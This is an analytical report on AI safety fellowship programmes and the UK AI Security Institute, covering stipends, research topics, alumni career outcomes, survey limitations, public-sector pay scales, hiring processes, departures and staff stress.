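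Company fellowships provide money and mentors, but fellows have to join the company's staff to work closely with its unreleased models. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes fellows as working mostly with openly available models and public services, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems. Astra offers about the same computing budget as Anthropic, so a well-funded nonprofit can provide similar conditions for this kind of research. The company's mentors would be harder to replace, although many of them also supervise fellows at MATS.

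Some places in Anthropic's programme have little to do with safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort. Two cover AI safety and security, and a third covers economics and policy. The other two are in machine-learning systems and performance, and in reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results). Fellows on these two tracks may well be learning skills that AI companies use to make models more capable. Anthropic's total of more than 200 fellows is therefore an unreliable measure of how many safety researchers it has trained.

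Anthropic's programme is harder to enter than the others, and higher pay is one likely reason. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. The same source gives acceptance rates of 3% to 10% for the other selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones.

### Why MATS cut its stipend, then raised it

A stipend lowers the cost of trying AI safety research, and the amount needed depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% said they would probably have been doing independent research without a mentor, and 21% would have been earning a salary at an ordinary technology company.

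Before that winter, MATS fellows had received $40 an hour. When MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average answer was $13.50 an hour. More than a third said they would have come for nothing, and the rest averaged $21.79. MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the grants, settled on $30, a rate that 85% of the alumni would have accepted. MATS estimated that the lower rate paid for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63.

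The cut looks sensible on those numbers, since lowering the hourly rate by a quarter paid for places that would not otherwise have existed, and MATS had heard of only one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend. But as MATS acknowledged, the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because $40 was too little. Alumni also answered after they knew how valuable the programme had been to them. One said the stipend also signalled that MATS was serious and wanted more than "fresh grads with nothing else to do".

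A low stipend recruits junior researchers cheaply but works poorly for experienced ones, so the people MATS missed probably differ from those who came. A student with a free summer can live on very little, but someone with children, a mortgage and ten years' seniority in a company can't. Free housing in Berkeley is also worth less to someone still paying for a home elsewhere. MATS could have lost many such applicants without noticing, since almost half of that winter's fellows were students and the programme was still filling its places with good people.

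MATS has since reversed the cut, at least before inflation. It paid the equivalent of $31.25 an hour for a 40-hour week in summer 2026 and is paying $40 for winter 2027. Competition may have contributed, as Anthropic's weekly stipend works out at about $96 an hour.

### Which subjects fellows work on

Fellows mostly choose among projects that mentors want to supervise, so a programme shapes their training largely through its choice of mentors. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 52% of final presentations featured interpretability. MATS thought this was too much and planned to broaden its range of research. By summer 2026, its streams also covered control, evaluations, governance, cybersecurity and agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical work on when people can trust an artificial agent).

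In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* gathered projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each project by research theme. Garg sees each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should study. The labels are a good guide to what the people running projects care about, but unless the lists give the number of places, a project with one fellow counts as much as a project with six. They also don't show whether employers want more people trained in those subjects.

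MATS is large enough for these choices to affect the whole field. In its report on winter 2023–24, it worried about steering the field unintentionally, because it was training about 60 people when there were only about 500 technical researchers. Its summer 2026 cohort was a fifth as large as the group of 600 technical researchers McAleese had counted a year earlier, though some fellows worked on policy.

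Companies choose fellowship topics that suit their own needs. Anthropic asks fellows to work on questions "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities", such as interpretability, AI security and how to supervise models on tasks that are hard for people to check. OpenAI's priorities include robustness, oversight of AI agents and prevention of serious misuse. Much of this research is useful outside the companies, particularly when fellows publish it, as more than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have. A government institute would probably want more people who can check a company's claims about its own models without the company's help.

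### Too many junior researchers?

Critics say the fellowships produce plenty of junior researchers but too few managers, founders and policy staff. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* shows this imbalance in a grid that sorts programmes by subject and competitiveness. At the most competitive level, it lists seven technical research programmes, but for people who want to work in management, operations or communications, it lists mostly ordinary jobs and incubators, which help people start organisations.

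Critics worry mainly about whom the fellowships select. Someone who narrowly fails a research fellowship's tests might make an excellent civil servant or run an organisation well, but a rejection from MATS is unlikely to make them think of either career. People who pass collect references and contacts that help them get all kinds of jobs in the field, including jobs that involve no research. Employers can then end up with managers whom a fellowship picked for their ability to do experiments.

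Some people who hire for the field think this is less of a problem than it looks. They say an employer can teach a good researcher to manage people, but can rarely teach a good manager enough mathematics and machine learning to decide which research to pursue. That is a sound argument for choosing former researchers to lead research teams, but not for making finance directors, press officers or officials who already know how to write regulations prove themselves as researchers first.

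A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* made a related complaint, that MATS might be moving too slowly towards policy work while governments were setting up AI safety institutes. The commenter thought its mentors and selection process might therefore attract a disproportionate number of fellows who wanted to join AI companies. That would be a serious problem for public-interest employers, who need people to interpret test results for ministers as well as people to run the tests.

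#### Thirteen mid-career entrants

Thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience told interviewers that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had ever made. They came from fields such as technology, law, policy and communications. At least three people in the wider set of interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight hiring stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests.

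Five interviewees on the hiring side said that questions meant to test applicants' values instead rewarded familiarity with the AI safety community, such as having attended its events or programmes. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging qualifications from outside the field. Such an employer can find it easier to assess a recent graduate with a fellowship than someone who has spent 20 years running a government department.

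The interviewers found most of these people through an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants and can't show how common their experience is. It does suggest that experienced entrants both lose months of income and face employers who don't know how to assess their unfamiliar résumés. A more generous stipend would help only with the lost income.

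#### How the programmes have responded

In summer 2026, MATS applicants could choose policy and strategy or technical governance as well as more technical tracks. By winter 2027, MATS had added a Founding and Field-Building track, for people who want to start organisations or help the field grow, and was seeking policy professionals who know how government works. It prefers fellows to work full-time in Berkeley or London, but may let exceptional candidates work remotely or for 20 hours a week, which could help people with families or existing jobs.

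Other fellowships have made similar changes. GovAI's summer 2027 fellowships include an applied track in London for people who work in communications, policy, operations or programme management. Larkin also lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, a programme for technical people who want to move into policy.

These tracks respond directly to the criticism, but they are new and may be small. If MATS gave ten of its 120 places to founders and field-builders, it would still mainly train researchers. Training more founders and field-builders would also require a different kind of mentor. A researcher can supervise an experiment in an hour a week, but someone learning to run an organisation needs to practise on a real one, and few organisations want to give an important job to someone who will leave after 12 weeks.

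## Where do fellows work afterwards?

About 80% of former MATS fellows work in AI safety, according to MATS, and two smaller programmes claim success rates of 90% and 70%. None of these figures distinguishes fellows who joined Anthropic from those who joined AISI. They also come largely from years when far fewer people were finishing fellowships and looking for jobs.

### 647 people from nine fellowships

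During a summer research project, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. This is the largest dataset of its kind, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* A third of the fellows were from MATS. Of the 647, 80 (12.4%) had done another AI safety fellowship before, and 72 (11.1%) did another one afterwards.

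| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| **All nine** | **647** | **12.4%** | **11.1%** |

The three fellowships left out of the table had 31 people or fewer each.

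ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, while the reverse was true of MATS fellows. Some people apparently use ERA to prepare for a more senior programme. Clay found 13 people who moved directly between ERA and GovAI, and another 13 who moved between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote programme.

Clay thought it inefficient that 11.1% of fellows went on to another fellowship. One reader replied that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. That is reasonable, but a second fellowship still takes up a place and a mentor's time, and the fellow still has no job at the end of it. The share who repeat is probably higher, because Clay included people who had not yet finished their first fellowship.

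Clay also roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, about 30 people, worked for leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He left out anyone who was explicitly on a safety team, so the total number working for AI companies must be higher. A reader asked him to break the number down by company and role, and he offered to look at it again. The number on safety teams matters more to public-interest employers, because a company's safety team is where a trained safety researcher is most likely to go.

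He estimated that the share still working in AI safety was close to what MATS reports for its own alumni. But he had no formal definition of AI safety work and says he was "eyeballing it a bit". He worked quickly, extracted some of the data with AI tools, and used his own judgment about who counted. He asks readers to treat the results as a rough indication, and agrees that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept as many people in the field as MATS. His counts of repeated fellowships are probably more reliable than his employment estimates, because people usually name their fellowships on their profiles.

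### Two MATS surveys from 2024

MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. By mid-2024, 72 of them (46%) had replied. Of these respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups for a total of 78%.

That is a generous definition of success, because it counts interns the same as permanent employees and includes independent researchers whose grants may be about to run out. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to try again. Just over half of the respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job since MATS, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If those who gave details were typical, only about a third of all respondents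 had found a job through interviews since MATS.

Only one of the 72 was working on AI capabilities, meaning research to make models more powerful. In September 2024, after MATS had stopped collecting data for its statistics, two more alumni told it that they were also working on capabilities. Safety staff at AI companies mostly chose the alignment category, so the 78% includes most of them. When a reader asked how many alumni worked for AI companies in any role, MATS said it was researching where each person had gone and would publish the results separately.

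The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. Of the 72 who did, 56 were in alignment work. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the others were in alignment work, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the share still in the field in 2024 was probably somewhat below 78%. If nonrespondents were half as likely to have stayed as respondents, the share would be 57%.

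MATS's review of its spring 2024 extension covers a smaller group, the 36 fellows who continued their research from April to July that year. They had passed a second round of selection, for which 50 people applied. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 answered a survey or gave an interview. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job.

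The same arithmetic gives wide ranges for both surveys.

| Outcome | Among those who replied | If no one else had this outcome | If everyone else did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey: in alignment work of any kind | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| 2024 survey: working or interning on alignment | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Extension: full-time in AI safety | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| Extension: without a job | 17% | 8% | 58% |

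Five months after finishing, a third of the extension fellows who replied were doing independent research, and four were studying for a doctorate. One had co-founded a research organisation, Decode Research. MATS counted only one person at a technical safety organisation, but it also reports that about 17% had found work at established organisations, apparently a broader category. By either count, few of these fellows had an ordinary job in AI safety.

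These outcomes differed from what the fellows had planned. Sixteen fellows answered a survey towards the end of the extension, and almost all named joining an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS could not identify anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and clearly succeeded, although one person got a technical job outside safety at such a company. Plans for academia worked out better, and two people started or continued a doctorate as they had hoped.

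Several fellows in this small group had tried to join AI companies and failed, and there were few jobs elsewhere. So the companies were not hiring these fellows away from public-interest employers who wanted to keep them. A higher salary at a government institute would not have helped someone it had no post for. Some fellows thought that doing MATS again was their best realistic option, which helps explain why people take a second fellowship.

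MATS saw the three fellows without jobs as a partial failure of its own. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in technical skill or research experience. It planned to offer more career coaching and to identify people at risk earlier, including those who needed visas.

### What programmes report now

MATS's more recent figures are higher than those from the extension. In the call for its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups that were still active. In its call for summer 2026, when 446 people had been through the programme, MATS gave roughly the same percentages for alumni in general. MATS now reports on its home page that more than 527 people have been through the programme and that 80% work in the field.

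Counting only people who finished before 2025 makes the figure more informative. Most fellows stay on for the extension, and if MATS counts the extension as working in AI safety, a recent cohort will have high retention almost automatically. People who finished before 2025 have mostly had to find another job or grant.

If MATS obtained the 80% by looking up almost every alumnus, as it said in 2024 it was doing, the true rate for its early cohorts must be well above the lower bound of 36%. Public profiles show where people work even if they don't answer surveys. They are less reliable for independent researchers, who can keep calling themselves that after their funding runs out.

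MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, the RAND Corporation, Redwood Research and METR. That total combines AI companies, a government institute and nonprofits, so it doesn't show whether most of these alumni work in the public interest or for companies. MATS's home page names 29 employers and academic research groups that have taken its alumni. Only four are large AI companies, but the list doesn't give the number of alumni at each place.

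The founders are also hard to classify. One respondent to the 2024 survey was co-founding a for-profit AI safety company with a product to sell. Others started research groups, which give later fellows more places to work in a field short of jobs. The founders of Apollo Research told MATS that their organisation would not exist without the programme. Another alumnus, who helped found the research group Timaeus, thought something like the group's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later, according to MATS's summary of the replies.

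Other programmes publish less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that LASR Labs gives its figure of 90% only in recruitment posts, and that the Talos Network gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. LASR counts alumni who "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", which could include someone who left a safety job after three months. Only two of the 17 programmes published the response rate of the survey behind their results. The audit prompted ML4Good, another training programme, to publish an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder.

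ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of the more than 200 people that ERA has supported. Four work at government AI institutes, and most of the rest are at nonprofits, think tanks and universities. None is listed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. ERA chose the names to highlight people working on AI risk, so the list is not a fair sample and can't show how often fellows go on to public-interest employers. At least one entry is also out of date. The list places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI, but according to ERA's own profile of her, she has since moved to Microsoft.

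### One career, several employers

Dennis's career shows why a single survey can mislead. She left ERA, pursued work with the United Nations and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI and then joined Microsoft to work on AI governance. A survey would have counted her as retained in public-interest work while she was at GovAI but would not today, although she has worked on AI governance throughout.

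After MATS in summer 2022, Johannes Treutlein began a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, where he tests how robust the company's alignment methods are. He has stayed in AI safety, but he worked for public-interest employers for only about two years.

Some fellows work outside companies. Thomas Larsen, from the same MATS cohort, continued his research at a nonprofit, left to start an advocacy organisation and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Joseph Bloom, a later MATS fellow, heads a research team at AISI. MATS and ERA picked these people for their websites, so their careers can't show how common each path is. They do show that people can move between types of employer several years after a fellowship, which a five-month survey would miss.

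### What employers are looking for

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about whom they wanted to hire. Their most common problem was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. An organisation may have money for five more junior researchers but nobody with time to supervise them. Many employers therefore hire only people who can work with little supervision from the start, and reject promising candidates who would need a year of help.

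The pay gap makes this shortage worse. Suppose a senior researcher at a nonprofit supervises four junior colleagues. If a company hires her away, the nonprofit loses her work and may be unable to replace any of the four when they leave. Paying enough to keep one senior person could protect several junior posts, while paying the juniors more would not add any supervision.

Employers told Teichman that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person themselves, or an endorsement from a colleague they trusted. Ordinary academic references helped much less, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", as one interviewee said. Employers use fellowships to find staff largely for this reason. But some said that three months was too short to show whether someone could work independently or had only done well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only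 four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

At AI companies, former fellows have a better chance at safety research jobs than at safety engineering jobs, especially if they know a subject such as model evaluation well. The companies said their researchers explore new methods, while their engineers build the successful ones into products without making the models worse at other tasks. The companies fill most of the engineering jobs from their existing staff, because the work requires years of software experience and can't be learned outside the companies.

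Government and policy employers had trouble finding people who understood how government works. Many strong technical candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch, or how officials make regulations. People learn much of this only by working inside an institution. Teichman's interviewees recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks instead of giving them policy projects to do alone.

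Employers also expected that, within two to five years, AI would leave them needing fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks and more people who could choose research questions, exercise judgement and direct AI systems. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice. Most technical organisations still preferred researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with MATS's head, describes the same preference and suggests that it is beginning to weaken.

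MATS's twenty-three interviews can't measure demand. MATS chose the organisations, spoke to relatively few people in governance, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. As the largest fellowship, it also benefits when employers say they rely on fellowships. The reported shortage of supervisors is more believable, because it is an awkward finding for an organisation that trains junior researchers.

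### More fellows than jobs

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If it grows by a quarter a year, close to the combined rate McAleese found in 2025, employers will create 500 to 1,000 new posts in a year. Kairos and Constellation expect about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, which would mean two to four fellows for each new post.

The ratio is rough. Some posts open because people leave, and some fellows return to a degree or a job they already had. But fellows also compete with experienced people who have never done a fellowship, and employers say they want seniority. These estimates would have to be far off for there to be a shortage of junior candidates rather than a surplus.

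High retention in the past is a poor guide to how many of this year's fellows will stay in the field. MATS's first four programmes trained about 157 people over roughly two years. Fellowships may now train more than 12 times as many in one year. Early alumni could stay partly because there were so few of them and funders were willing to pay for independent research. If 80% of this year's fellows tried to stay, they would need about 1,600 jobs, doctoral places or grants.

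Kidd thinks people who fail to get into AI safety have fewer alternatives than those turned down by Harvard or Google, who can go to another good university or technology company. He suggests that many rejected applicants would do best to start a doctorate in computer science or build their skills at an ordinary technology firm, and admits that this will disappoint anyone who expects powerful AI soon. Some may return to AI safety later with the experience that employers want, but a survey that ends after a year would record them as lost to the field.

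### Comparing fellows with people who were turned down

None of the results above shows what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. Programmes already have the application scores, and evaluators could look up how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The method is called regression discontinuity because evaluators look for a jump in outcomes at the cut-off score.

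Comparing people just above and just below the line works only if they are otherwise similar. Some evidence suggests they are, because assessors are bad at fine distinctions. The audit describes a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers. He had rated the two who later did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Small samples are a more serious problem. If a programme compared 30 fellows who only just got in with 30 applicants who only just missed, it might find 80% of the fellows and 65% of the others working in AI safety 18 months later. The margin of error on that 15-percentage-point difference would be about 22 points either way, so the fellowship might have had no effect. Four programmes of that size could pool their results and halve the margin to about 11 points, which would be enough to detect the difference.

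Another objection is that a comparison at the cut-off can't measure how much a course helps its best participants. An organiser at ML4Good said that it runs its courses mainly for the best three people in a group of 15. The audit's author replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true of getting a job in the field, but it is less obviously true of what they do there, since a mentor or co-founder they meet on a fellowship could change the direction of their career.

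Some readers suggested that MATS should go further and choose by lottery among its best applicants for one cohort. Kidd was reluctant, saying that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they supervise, and that the most important results take six to 18 months to appear, a long wait if powerful AI may be only a few years away. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change how fellows are selected. A programme would need those applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data.

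Kidd also argues that MATS exists mainly to help talented people enter AI safety sooner, including many who would have got there eventually. If so, programmes should compare how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field. A fellowship that gets a capable researcher into the field a year earlier is useful even if both groups end up in the same jobs.

Kidd says that MATS is working on a new impact analysis and that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail but hasn't published the results. Outsiders would learn the most from a published analysis that included rejected applicants.

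### Following people for longer

A comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests following people from several training programmes over time and comparing their outcomes. Public profiles show most people's employers, which would make this easier. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to take part. If it recorded each person's employer every year, it could show how long fellows stay in government or nonprofit jobs and where they go next.

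The same records could show how many fellows stay in public-interest work and how many stay in the field at all. Each year, an evaluator would record whether each fellow works for a public-interest employer, works on a safety team at an AI company, has another job at an AI company or has left the field. Independent researchers and doctoral students would need their own categories, since many are still deciding where to work. MATS can already count more than 200 alumni at particular organisations, so it could probably publish a first version of this breakdown without another survey.

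## Can government AI institutes hire and keep researchers on public pay?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a technical team of about 100 people while paying almost all of them £145,000 a year or less. A government can therefore recruit AI researchers for far less than AI companies pay. Retention is harder to judge because AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate, but it has had three directors since 2023 and has lost its chief scientist.

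### How AISI gets to £145,000

A civil servant's base salary depends on their grade. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays its technical staff a technical talent allowance. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, explains that the allowance is ordinary salary under a civil service name, and that staff can spend it however they like. This lets AISI offer a researcher almost twice the base salary without raising pay for everyone else on the same grade.

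The full salary scale appears in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advertisement for people who could work on controlling future AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour. Each pension figure in the table is 28.97% of the corresponding base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
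| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

A Level 7 researcher's package is therefore worth about £166,600. The pension contribution would be about £42,000 instead of £21,600 if it applied to the whole salary. AISI doesn't say in the advertisement why it leaves the allowance out, but the likely reason is that civil service pensions depend on "pensionable" earnings and AISI doesn't count the allowance towards them.

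Each year, most civil servants add 2.32% of their pensionable pay to the annual pension they will receive in retirement. Two years at Level 7 would add about £3,500 to a researcher's annual pension, before any adjustment for inflation. If the allowance were included, the increase would be about £6,700. The difference may not matter to someone who plans to leave after two years, but it would grow over a whole career at AISI.

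Between April and August 2026, AISI moved £4,860 of the advertised salary for Level 4 posts from the allowance to the base, which rose from £42,495 to £47,355. The total stayed at £85,000 to £95,000, but the employer would have paid about £1,400 a year more towards a new recruit's pension.

The totals have not changed for longer than that. An advertisement from before February 2025, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, offered £85,000 to £135,000 for Levels 4 to 6, the same range as in August 2026. Individuals could still be promoted or move up within a band, but inflation reduced the value of the bands over at least 18 months in which the companies' shares rose sharply.

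AISI mentions the allowance only for technical jobs. Its policy staff presumably earn ordinary civil service salaries, even though public-interest employers also struggle to find people who understand both AI and government.

### What it offers besides money

AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, according to a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. The article said many had "walked away from multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies", and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". It doesn't say how many turned down such offers, or how many years of pay each offer covered. The claim is plausible for experienced researchers, given what the companies pay, but it may not be true of most of the team.

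AISI promises recruits early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, contact with senior officials, freedom to choose research without worrying about a product, and opportunities to publish. These might persuade someone to accept less money, so it matters whether AISI can deliver them.

AISI has unusually good access to models for a public body. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. However, its researchers don't learn how companies train their leading models, and the companies can refuse access altogether. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model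 from AISI. If companies do this often, AISI will lose one of its best arguments for persuading researchers to join.

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he says he expected to give up most technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought companies were the right place for it. He now calls that "a bad take". Companies remain the easiest place for work that needs very large training runs or complete access to a model's internals, but he thinks their safety teams choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He also thinks independent researchers may find approaches the companies have missed.

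One of Irving's examples is AI control. When AISI began this research, no developer had control defences in place, so AISI's researchers simulated them and tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed their own monitoring systems. Irving doesn't claim that AISI caused this, but the example shows that a government team can work on a safety problem before companies have defences to test.

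AISI's researchers also influence policy. Within days of arriving, Irving was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted AISI's warning about the pace of AI development to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Few junior researchers can expect a head of government to read their employer's findings. But AISI has no regulatory power, so when its researchers find a dangerous flaw, they have to rely on the company to fix it.

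Publishing is more restricted than the recruitment material suggests. According to the New York Times, AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons not to publish a method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot, but unpublished work won't help much for a researcher who wants to become a professor.

Irving's account is also a recruitment pitch. He calls AISI his favourite job to date and invites senior researchers to apply for his post, but he doesn't discuss pay. He had already worked at two leading AI companies, so he may have found the lower salary easier to accept than a younger colleague would.

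### Faster hiring than the rest of government

Money is only one reason specialists avoid government jobs. UK government departments told the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that both salaries and civil service recruitment processes made it hard to hire and keep cybersecurity staff, according to Computer Weekly. The watchdog's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that one in three cybersecurity roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

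Other digital jobs were also hard to fill. A parliamentary committee, citing a January 2025 government review, reported that half of digital and data recruitment campaigns had failed. It gave the example of technical architects, who design computer systems and whose public and private pay differed by 35%, according to Information Security Buzz.

The pay gap between AISI and AI companies is much larger than 35%, yet AISI has managed to recruit. Its allowance helps, and so does a simpler application process. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. AISI says it doesn't require the rigid answer formats that civil service interviews often use. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, while non-technical recruits must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

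Security vetting still limits what some recruits can do. The lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who has just moved from California may have to wait before working on the most sensitive projects.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight openings. Four were for specific jobs, and four were expressions of interest, which invite people to get in touch in case a suitable post comes up. That is few vacancies for an organisation of its size, and proportionally far fewer than in government cybersecurity. A short list can mean that AISI has filled its posts or that it can't afford more.

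The comparison suggests that a public employer can compete for specialists if it can set its own technical pay and run its own hiring. It can't show how much each of these helps, because AISI also offers more interesting research and a better-known mission than a typical government IT department.

### Who has left, and where they went

The departures on public record are mostly of senior staff. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted in 2025 to a post in AISI's parent department. Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

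Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up AISI, took over as its director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In September, Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair of AISI and became an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

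Irving joined in December 2023, started work the following April and announced in 2026 that he was leaving. He wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research, though he expected to keep advising AISI. The date he left is unclear, but he wrote his account after AISI had tested Mythos in April, and by November AISI's careers page listed him as its former chief scientist.

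That page also describes Yarin Gal as a former research director, without saying when he left. He is a professor at Oxford, and the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) shows that his research group there was hiring in August 2026. The post pays £35,681 to £39,424, little more than half of AISI's Level 3 pay, so researchers who follow a senior colleague from government to a university can face a second pay cut. Peter Wallich, a former AISI risk adviser, now works at the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

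Ilott, Irving, Gal and Wallich all moved to, or stayed with, a government body, a university or a nonprofit. All four would count as successes if the measure is public-interest retention, though AISI lost them. But the sample is small and skewed toward senior staff, because an engineer's move to Anthropic is less likely to make news than a chief scientist's departure.

Senior researchers also seem hard to replace. In August 2025, AISI advertised for a research director to develop its mid-level and junior researchers. In October 2026, it again invited expressions of interest in a research director post. AISI has employed more than one research director, so the same job may not have been vacant the whole time. But the adverts fit with hiring managers telling MATS that the field lacks people who can supervise others.

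Retention is hard to judge from headcounts. AISI said in August 2025 that its technical team had 100 people, and the New York Times put AISI's total staff at roughly 100 the following May. Those figures are hard to reconcile exactly, and a steady total of 100 is consistent with five departures a year or 40. AISI could show how well it retains technical staff by publishing the share who leave each year and the type of employer they join, without naming anyone.

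In July 2026 the new Burnham government made AISI's future less certain by disbanding its parent department and moving the department's work to a larger one. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. A researcher with a company offer may not want to wait a year to find out how the new department works.

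### Stress, sick leave and a growing workload

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI staff had gone on sick leave because of stress. Tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fears about how quickly AI was advancing had lowered morale and caused burnout, according to *AI company staff complain of stress from psychological pressure*, a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

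Babel, a Ukrainian news site, adds that the staff on leave were receiving psychological help and that four other people had described the strain of testing deadlines. A former employee said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest models, partly because the models might help create viruses unlike any in nature.

These accounts depend on unnamed sources and don't give the number of people on leave. They are also hard to reconcile with Irving's warm description of AISI. However, he was a senior leader writing some months earlier, and people who test models to a company's deadline may have a very different job. The strong sense of mission that leads people to accept lower pay could also make it harder for them to stop working.

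A pay rise would do little to solve these problems. AISI can't control when companies release models, so it needs enough testers to handle several releases at once, and managers who will make people take time off. Moving to a company might not help an exhausted researcher either, since staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly complained of similar problems.

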